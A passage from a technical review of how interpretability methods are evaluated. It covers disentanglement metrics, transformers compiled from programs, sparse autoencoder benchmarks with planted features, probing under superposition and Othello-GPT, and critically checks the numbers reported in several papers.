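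| About 0 for noise | Fails: up to 0.95 | Partly: moderately inflated | Passes |

MCC misses lost variables because it averages only over matched pairs. R² reflects the loss better, falling roughly in line with the share of independent variables that remain. Removing a variable that was the cube of another left R² and DCI-D near 1, as it should. But when the removed variable depended on two others together, the scores fell as if information had been lost.

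How much this matters depends on how widely the variables vary relative to their means. If current and resistance vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its mean, a linear probe given both can predict their product, voltage, with an R² of 0.98. If two independent variables are centred on zero, a linear probe predicts their product with an R² of 0.

The theoretical and experimental results for DCI-D conflict. A proof in the paper shows that with unlimited data, DCI-D stays at 1 however many independent variables are missing from the representation, because a variable that no activation predicts has no importance and drops out of the average. In the experiment with 1,000 samples, it declined steadily. One possible reason is that common tree-based predictors rescale the importances for each variable to add up to 1, so chance fits count as much as real ones. DCI-D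 can also be below 1 for a perfect representation. This happens when each of the circuit's four quantities has its own activation, because the activation for temperature also predicts resistance.

Extra activations can lower MCC because networks can spread one variable over several of them. For example, a network might encode the angle of a fully rotating joint as its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle exactly. If all angles are equally likely, the angle's correlation with its sine is only 0.78, so MCC is at most 0.78, and a linear probe for the angle has an R² of 0.61. In the experiments, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two activations per variable to 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D correctly stayed near 1.

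DCI-D failed on dense linear mixtures instead. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 activations per variable to 0.80 with ten, although every activation still mixed several variables. Someone comparing a wide network with a narrow one could mistake this rise for better separation. The paper's opening summary describes R² as robust to extra activations, but its results table marks R² as failing, and R² collapsed for one representation with nonlinear mixtures.

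### Correlation can raise or lower MCC

For the two mixed activations above, let ρ be the correlation between z₁ and z₂. The correlation between the first activation and z₁ is

(0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

and the correlation between the second activation and z₂ is

(0.8 − 0.6ρ) / √(1 − 0.96ρ)

MCC is the average of the two. The table compares it with MCC for a 45-degree rotation, whose activations are proportional to z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁.

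| Correlation ρ | First activation with z₁ | Second activation with z₂ | MCC | MCC after 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

As ρ approaches 1, z₁ and z₂ become nearly the same variable. The first activation is then about 1.4 times that variable and the second about 0.2 times, so both correlate with it almost perfectly and MCC approaches 1, although the mixing has not changed. After the 45-degree rotation, the shared part cancels in z₂ − z₁, leaving an activation that correlates weakly with both variables, and MCC falls towards 0.5.

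Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for linearly mixed representations as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. Their derivation covers activations of the form z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1, and the 45-degree rotation is an exception to their statement. Correlation can therefore make MCC misleading in either direction. The linear probe's R² stays at 1 because both rotations are invertible.

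They also count DCI-D's near-zero scores for mixed representations as false negatives. This is fair if the theorem being tested allows linear mixing, but a low score is correct if the theorem guarantees a separate coordinate for each variable.

In a simulator, the simplest remedy is to calculate MCC on states in which the variables vary independently. When that is impossible, conditional tests can separate the variables' effects. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score based on such tests, called T-MEX. The experimenter first lists which variables each activation should measure, then tests whether each activation is still related to each variable when all the other variables are held fixed. T-MEX is the number of test results that disagree with the list, so lower is better.

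If the list assigns one variable to each activation, both mixed activations in the example fail. The first still varies with z₂ when z₁ is fixed, even if the two variables are strongly correlated. A correct representation would average at most 0.1 disagreements, assuming a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and tests that always detect a real relation. With enough data, however, an activation that depends slightly on a second variable adds as much to the count as one that mixes the two thoroughly. The count also cannot be used with the full list of circuit variables, because fixing current and resistance also fixes voltage and leaves no variation to test.

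### Chance correlations in large networks

Even random activations correlate slightly with a latent variable in a finite sample, and MCC picks out the best matches. Joshi and colleagues estimate that if m random activations greatly outnumber the latent variables, MCC over n samples will be at least roughly

√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. From their experiments, they conclude that the ratio m/n governs this inflation and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds 0.1. They warn that studies of language models, which have thousands of activations, routinely exceed this limit.

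Their own formula does not support this rule for large networks.

| Activations m | Samples n | Ratio m/n | Estimated score from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The network with 4,096 activations and 500 samples exceeds the limit by a factor of 82, but its estimated score from noise is lower than the estimate for ten activations and 100 samples, which is exactly at the limit. Doubling the activations from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the estimate only from 0.18 to 0.19, while cutting the samples to a quarter doubles it. The estimate depends on how n compares with the logarithm of m. For such a network, a score of 0.2 from 500 samples would mean little, but noise could not explain a score of 0.8.

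The ratio may have looked decisive because of how the experiments varied it. The formula's values in the paper's comparison correspond to ten activations, with the sample shrinking from 100 to 10. The reported scores are also surprisingly high. At a ratio of 0.5, MCC was about 0.83, whereas the formula gives 0.48. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula's poor accuracy for small m and n. But with ten random activations and 20 samples, the largest correlation for each variable averages only about 0.43, and MCC cannot exceed the average of these maxima. Four samples would give roughly the reported score, so the experiment may have used only the fifth of the data set aside for testing predictors.

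A baseline makes any such rule unnecessary. The experimenter can shuffle the latent states so they no longer match their activations, then recalculate MCC with the same m, n and d. Joshi and colleagues recommend a baseline with random activations, but shuffling preserves the correlations among the real activations, which reduce the number of independent chances for a lucky match. Chance matches do not inflate the R² of a well-regularised probe on held-out data, because a chance fit to the training data does not carry over to new samples.

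### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can check scores on hand-built representations, but these representations do not compute anything, so testing claims about how a network uses its variables requires networks with known algorithms. Most of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind most language models. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information between positions, and layers called MLPs process each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

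*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. It implements operations on single positions as MLPs and operations that combine positions as attention heads, and it gives each variable its own set of dimensions, orthogonal to those of the other variables.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP writes a variable called is_x, which is 1 wherever the token is "x", and an attention head then averages is_x over the positions so far. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two each hold one of the computed variables.

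Lindner and colleagues suggested using such models to check probe results, and this small program shows why that is useful. One input dimension is also 1 wherever the token is "x", so a linear probe for is_x would score perfectly on the input, before the network has computed is_x. The information is present in the input, but treating the probe's score as evidence of the program's variable would place that variable too early in the network.

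Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and their variables line up with single dimensions. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a linear map to compress the residual stream while keeping the outputs and the results of each layer as close as possible to the original. The counting program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. With eight, the compressed network kept the important variables mostly separate, discarded unneeded tokens and stored position information in overlapping directions, a form of superposition.

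Compression can also make the known answer wrong. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. A researcher who trusted the program's labels could then reject a correct interpretation. Even for uncompressed models, Lindner and colleagues describe success as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique", since a method might rely on their unusually tidy layout.

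### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used compiled programs as templates for training more natural networks. It has 86 small transformers, each with a known circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out its task. Fifty-nine of the programs came from *TracrBench* (2024), a collection generated with language models.

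During training, the experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces one component's output with its output on a second input. If that component corresponds to a variable in the program, the network's answer should change exactly as the program's answer does when the variable takes its value from the second input. Other components could still influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues added a "strict" penalty for any change in the answer when they swap the output of a component outside the circuit. The 16 main models passed both kinds of swap on all validation data.

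The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than compiled weights do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of weights in one layer was from that of an ordinarily trained network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the one trained with swaps. However, networks with similar weight distributions may still arrange information differently. The swaps also act on whole attention heads and MLPs, so they determine which component carries a variable but not how that component encodes it. InterpBench is therefore better suited to testing claims about circuits than claims about coordinates or directions.

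The intervention also affects how well the prescribed circuit describes the network. Replacing the output of a component outside the circuit with its output on another input, or with its average, has almost no effect. But in one model, replacing it with zeros changed 75 per cent of answers for the median such component. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it creates activations the network never normally has. Replacing the outputs of all the outside components with their averages at once left accuracy at between 63 and 100 per cent on classification tasks, and between 0 and 52.5 per cent on two numerical tasks with a strict tolerance. Gupta and colleagues had trained the main models with swaps of one outside component at a time, and trained later models with swaps of random groups.

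The benchmark separated methods that earlier comparisons could not. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, was significantly better at finding the known circuits than node-level subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly, and small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

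Earlier comparisons often used circuits that people had found by hand. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the model's components, some outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP, which the original analysis had not studied, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time. A method that correctly found this MLP would have scored lower for disagreeing with the published circuit.

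### Later benchmarks and larger models

The InterpBench models each perform one small task, so they have too few features to test sparse autoencoders or superposition properly. The collection is also hard to extend. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only eight of the resulting networks passed their check. They then trained a network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers. On 16 unseen cases, its median score for picking out the right connections was 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so this result covers only partly artificial transformers.

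*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering five language models and four tasks. The contents of these models' representations are not known by construction. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, was best at locating the variables that a task requires, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

Another approach is to put a known algorithm inside a pretrained model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains the model to follow RASP programs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes the circuit directly into the weights. In Granite 4.2, an open language model, one circuit of 109 gates needed 440,000 non-zero weights, or 0.012 per cent of the total, and took less than a second to compile. Interpretability methods would then have to find a known mechanism among billions of ordinary weights, which is a harder test than finding it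 in an otherwise empty network. But the mechanism would still have a layout designed by an engineer, and training might never produce one like it.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction, rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs and using interventions to find a short part of each program that was sufficient for the task. The method often recovered a simple program from networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training. This is evidence that training can produce algorithms like the ones researchers compile, at least in small networks with tasks that suit RASP.

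## Tests of sparse autoencoders and probes on planted concepts

Researchers plant known features to test methods designed for networks that may store many thousands of features. Some generate artificial activations from chosen directions. Others generate sentences with known properties and run them through real language models. Both groups can then compare what a method finds with what they planted.

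### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for thousands of directions that mostly overlap only a little. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store more features than they have dimensions by using such overlapping directions. An activation vector x is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

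where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, so the scheme works only if most of the strengths are zero for any given input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength for each learned feature in a single step and sets most of these strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction and adds the results. The set of learned directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the sum is close to the original activation while few features are active.

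The main versions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the k strongest features for every input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets any feature strength below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. Matching-pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, choosing each to fit what the earlier ones did not reconstruct.

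Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how much of the activations' variance the SAE reconstructs or whether a language model can describe what each learned feature responds to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that such scores are broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found anything the network learned.

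### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 of them were active in each artificial activation. The SAEs' settings matched the planted data, with 3,200 learned features and a target of 20 active per activation.

When all the planted features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

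A rough calculation shows why wrong directions can reconstruct so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it, so it accounts for 0.36², or 13 per cent, of the vector's squared length. Picking 20 directions in turn, each to fit what remains, leaves only about 0.87²⁰, or 6 per cent, unexplained, even if none of them is a true feature. With a dictionary this large, explaining 67 per cent is therefore no evidence that the true features were recovered.

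In a second setting, some features fired thousands of times as often as others, as seems to happen in real networks. All four versions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. These percentages weight rare and common features equally. Given the firing rates in the experiment, the most frequent 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. The SAEs had therefore found the features behind much of the firing, but they would still be a poor tool for finding a concept that appears once in 100,000 inputs.

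### A larger benchmark with related features

Independent random features are unrealistic, because real concepts overlap and nest. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of them belong to small trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings can't fire together, much as "golden retriever" requires "dog" and rules out "poodle". The features are also weakly correlated, and on average 34 are active at once.

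The SAEs had 4,096 features, fewer than the number planted, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models themselves. Each learned feature was scored as a detector of the planted feature it matched best. The F1 score combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true firings that it catches, and a perfect score is 1. Of the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent planted features averaged 0.974.

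The comparison favours the probes, which trained on the true labels. An SAE with a quarter as many features as the data can also reduce its reconstruction error by blending several planted features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and consider it part of the problem SAEs need to solve, since the same mismatch exists in language models.

Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but some of the worst recovery of the planted features. When the experimenters crowded the features into fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but their recovery got worse, while the other SAEs explained less variance. We would expect this from the calculation above, because picking directions one after another can fit a vector very well using directions unrelated to the features that produced it.

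### Which indirect scores track recovery

Planted features also make it possible to test the scores that researchers use on real language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their ranking on each score with their true ranking. The true ranking used the average cosine similarity between matched learned and planted directions. (Chanin calls this MCC, but it compares directions, whereas the MCC of earlier sections compares values across samples.)

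Three of the scores could be adapted to planted features. Sparse probing trains a probe to detect a concept from only a few SAE features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most to a probe for one class and checks that probes for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that confuses two concepts and measures how much of the confusion disappears after deleting features linked to the unwanted concept. The table gives each score's rank correlation with true recovery, where 1 means that the two give the same order. From left to right, the columns are for 1, 4 and 16 SAE features used in probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted for the other two scores.

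| Score | Fewest features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of planted features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, planted features too rare for the SAE to cover | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery fairly well. TPP has no relation to recovery at the usual setting of 10. It tracks recovery better on rare features that the SAE was not expected to learn, though there should be no relation for those features. SCR's relation to recovery reverses as more features are deleted. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted directions and strengths, and even at the usual setting it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training when 500 features were deleted, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin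 recommends against using either metric.

Even a score that ranks SAEs correctly may not show that any of them is good. With 16 features, probes for single planted features were more than 99 per cent accurate on almost every trained SAE, although average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other common scores, automated descriptions of features and a test of editing facts, need real language, so Chanin could not compare them with true recovery.

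Korznikov and colleagues examined those two scores and others by training SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with parts of each SAE frozen at random values. The table shows results for BatchTopK. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing with a single SAE feature.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
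| Directions held near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every score. Their headline figures take the probing result from one baseline and the editing result from another. The baseline in the second row is also less random than it sounds, because its directions could change in training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That limit still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change these features substantially. The wholly frozen baselines support the conclusion better. An SAE with random directions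 comes within 0.03 of the trained one on probing, so the probing score alone is weak evidence that the directions mean anything.

TopK's frozen baselines were also competitive, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simple setting. But they also argue that these scores cannot measure recovery, and if that is right, the inference doesn't follow. On the SynthSAEBench data, TopK again recovered features better than the other three versions.

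### Features that a linear probe cannot read

A probe can also miss a variable that the network encodes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linearly represented features, each of which adds its own direction to the activations, from linearly accessible features, which a linear probe can read. Under superposition, a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

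They illustrate this with three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two concepts active at a time. The arithmetic is simplest if the three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero. Suppose active concepts have strengths between 0 and 1, and a probe must detect whether the strength of concept 1, z₁, exceeds 0.5. A linear probe gives each direction a weight. Since the directions sum to zero, so do the weights, and a probe that gives concept 1 a weight of 1 and concept 2 a weight of 0 must give concept 3 a weight of −1.

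This probe makes no errors on training data that contain only concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together. Its output is z₁ in the first case and −z₃ in the second, so it exceeds 0.5 exactly when z₁ does. But when concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the output is z₁ − z₃. With z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the probe outputs 0.3 and gives the wrong answer. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, it misses three quarters of the cases in which z₁ exceeds 0.5. Retraining on all three pairs does not fully solve the problem, because the true boundary in the plane is now a bent line.

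The activation still contains the answer. The point 0.9f₁ + 0.6f₃ can also be written as 0.3f₁ − 0.6f₂ or as f₁ + 0.1f₂ + 0.7f₃, but the first alternative has a negative strength and the second has three active concepts. Only the original description satisfies the rules. Finding it takes a nonlinear method, called sparse coding, which searches for the sparsest set of strengths h that reproduces the activation y from a dictionary W. In practice it minimises

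½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the last term penalises the total size of the strengths. An algorithm called FISTA solves this separately for each activation through repeated small corrections, whereas an SAE's encoder has to produce the strengths in one step.

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, and the researchers' simulations suggest roughly doubling the sparse coding figure. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions would still fall between the two.

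This seems to conflict with SynthSAEBench, where linear probes detected planted features almost perfectly despite heavy superposition, but the two tasks differ in how much interference the probe faces. A typical active feature in SynthSAEBench has a strength of about 4.5. The 33 other features active at the same time add a combined noise of about 0.9 along its direction, so a simple threshold can tell whether the feature is on. In one of the main settings of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 concepts share 47 dimensions and 10 are active. The noise is then about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probe has to classify whether a concept's strength is above 0.5, not just whether the concept is present. The test also uses combinations that were left out of training.

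Under superposition, a low R² or MCC is poor evidence that a concept is absent. For uncorrelated concepts, the average R² of linear probes cannot exceed the number of dimensions divided by the number of concepts, whatever the directions. This limit is two thirds in the three-concept example and would be under 0.05 in SynthSAEBench. A feature that fires once in 500 inputs has so little variance that a probe may have an R² of 0.04 and still detect nearly every firing. With 10,000 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an MCC of 0.07 for linear probes, but the probe for z₁ still scored about 0.93 at separating high from low values, where guessing scores 0.5.

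### What happens when the true dictionary is supplied

Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the planted directions to see whether the problem was solvable. With between 50 and 10,000 concepts, it reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and was about 97 per cent accurate at judging z₁ on new ones. When sparse coding learned its own dictionary, it did well with up to 500 concepts and was 92 per cent accurate on new combinations, against 83 per cent for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, its MCC fell to about 0.3. SAE features did not consistently improve on probing the raw activations at any size.

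More data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the MCC of sparse coding with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU got worse.

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its one-step encoder picks the wrong features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have changed their conclusion about which matters more. Their abstract in the conference proceedings attributes the failure to the encoder and reports that per-example inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The current version of the paper attributes it to the dictionary and reports that replacing the encoder brings no meaningful improvement. Its detailed results suggest that the answer depends on the number of concepts. With 100 concepts,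 TopK's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the planted ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations with that dictionary, about twice what the SAE's own encoder achieved in the training-size experiment. With 5,000 concepts, only 3 per cent of the features that TopK activated were correct, and the learned directions were mostly wrong, which no encoder could make up for.

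On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6 for linear probes on the raw activations and 94.6 for a TopK SAE. None of these tasks holds out particular combinations of concepts, so they do not test for the failure found with planted concepts.

### Sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain

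In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted concepts in text instead of in activations. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated certain sentences to control how often two of these values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained SAEs and linear probes on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on separate sentences.

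The MCC for an SAE is the average, over concept values, of each value's correlation with its most strongly correlated feature. For the probes, it uses each probe's own output instead of a feature. The probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and declined beyond it, as we would expect if the probes increasingly relied on the other concept. One kind of SAE, the SSAE, had steady scores all the way to a correlation of 1. It trains on the differences in activations between paired sentences in which some concepts change. Several identifiability theorems require this kind of paired data.

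Mueller and colleagues used four scores, together called DCI-ES, to find out why the SAEs had low MCCs. Disentanglement (DCI-D) is high if each feature matters for only one concept, and completeness is high if each concept depends on only one feature. Informativeness measures how accurately a probe on the features predicts the concepts, and explicitness measures whether a simple probe is enough. The SAEs scored high on everything except completeness. Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. This spreading lowers MCC, as it did for the hand-built representations.

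### Steering one concept and moving others

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature would change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the best-correlated feature for each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the rest of the language model run. They measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

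Selectivity is the size of a feature's effect on its target concept divided by its summed effects on the values of the other three concepts. Independence is the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept divided by the summed effects of the other concepts' features on it. Both can exceed 1. The table gives averages for SAEs trained with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two concepts.

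| SAE | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one. A side effect on tense or voice also counts twice, because anything that raises the log-odds of the past tense lowers those of the present by the same amount. Even so, steering one of these features still changes other concepts considerably. Some features did much better than average,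 and the best SSAE feature in Pythia had a selectivity of 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so it cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This shows that the features do not interact, but it is compatible with any amount of spillover, and a selective feature must have none. Suppose that one feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 4 and of science by 2, and another raises them by 1 and 3. If steering both raises each by 5, the effects add perfectly, even though each feature changes both concepts.

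Mueller and colleagues measured the effects of all these interventions with probes trained on the final layer to recognise the concepts. They used changes in the probes' outputs as a stand-in for changes in behaviour, rather than scoring text generated by the models. They checked the probes' accuracy on ordinary sentences. But setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations unlike those of any ordinary sentence, and a probe for science could respond to them even if the model were no more likely to write about science. Some of the measured spillover and intended effects could therefore come from the probes, so the experiment does not establish that intervening on the features changes the model's output. Classifying the tense, voice, sentiment and domain of generated text would test whether the spillover and the intended effects occur there too.

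### How far the planted data assume the theory

The artificial activations in these studies are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure an SAE is designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as a minimum test. They argue that an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real language model, whose activations may not have this structure.

That argument works only if the planted problem is no harder than the real one. As a rough check, the rule that fitted the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues implies that reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, even when the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues used 100. When all features fired equally often, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations did determine the directions, so the other SAEs failed because of their own limitations. When the rates were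 unequal, nobody has shown that the rare features can be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues maintain that a more realistic setting would only be harder, but real activations may be less crowded. SynthSAEBench is easier by the same rule, since it needs about 420 dimensions and has 768, but the SAEs tested on it still fell short.

Success on planted data would be weaker evidence than failure, because it would show only that a method works if the theory used to build the data is right. A network might, for example, store the robot arm's shoulder angle as a position around a circle. There would be no single direction to recover, and an SAE would probably divide the circle into arcs and give each its own feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list such curved features among the alternatives their benchmark does not yet cover. They also note that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs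 on language models, including good probing results for Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction. This makes the benchmark more credible, but nobody has checked whether data built on a rival theory would produce the same patterns.

Conclusions can also depend on details of the planted data that nobody knows how to set realistically. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

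Tests on labelled sentences require fewer assumptions, because the activations come from real language models and nobody chose how those models store tense. But the experimenters still chose the concepts. If an SAE needs ten features for tense, one cannot tell from the sentence labels whether the SAE split one variable into ten pieces or the model distinguishes ten things that grammarians group under one name.

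## Sequence models trained on games, programs and hidden Markov processes

In the last section, researchers chose in advance how the artificial activations stored each feature. With games and simple programs, researchers can test a network without making that choice. The rules determine the state at every step, but the network is trained only on lists of moves or commands, and it may represent the state in any form or not at all. An experimenter can replay a list to compute the true state at each step and compare it with the activations.

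### Othello-GPT

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input did not include the colours of the discs or which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games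 cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong when given activations from the seventh layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
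|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained on random games | 22.2 | 1.7 |

After t moves the board holds t + 4 discs, so about 53 per cent of squares are occupied on average over a game. Discs never leave the board, so these squares are easy to identify. A probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed their colours would be wrong about 26.6 per cent of the time. This helps explain the untrained network's score: the network seems to provide information about which squares are occupied and almost nothing about their colour. Linear probes on the trained networks did only slightly better, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

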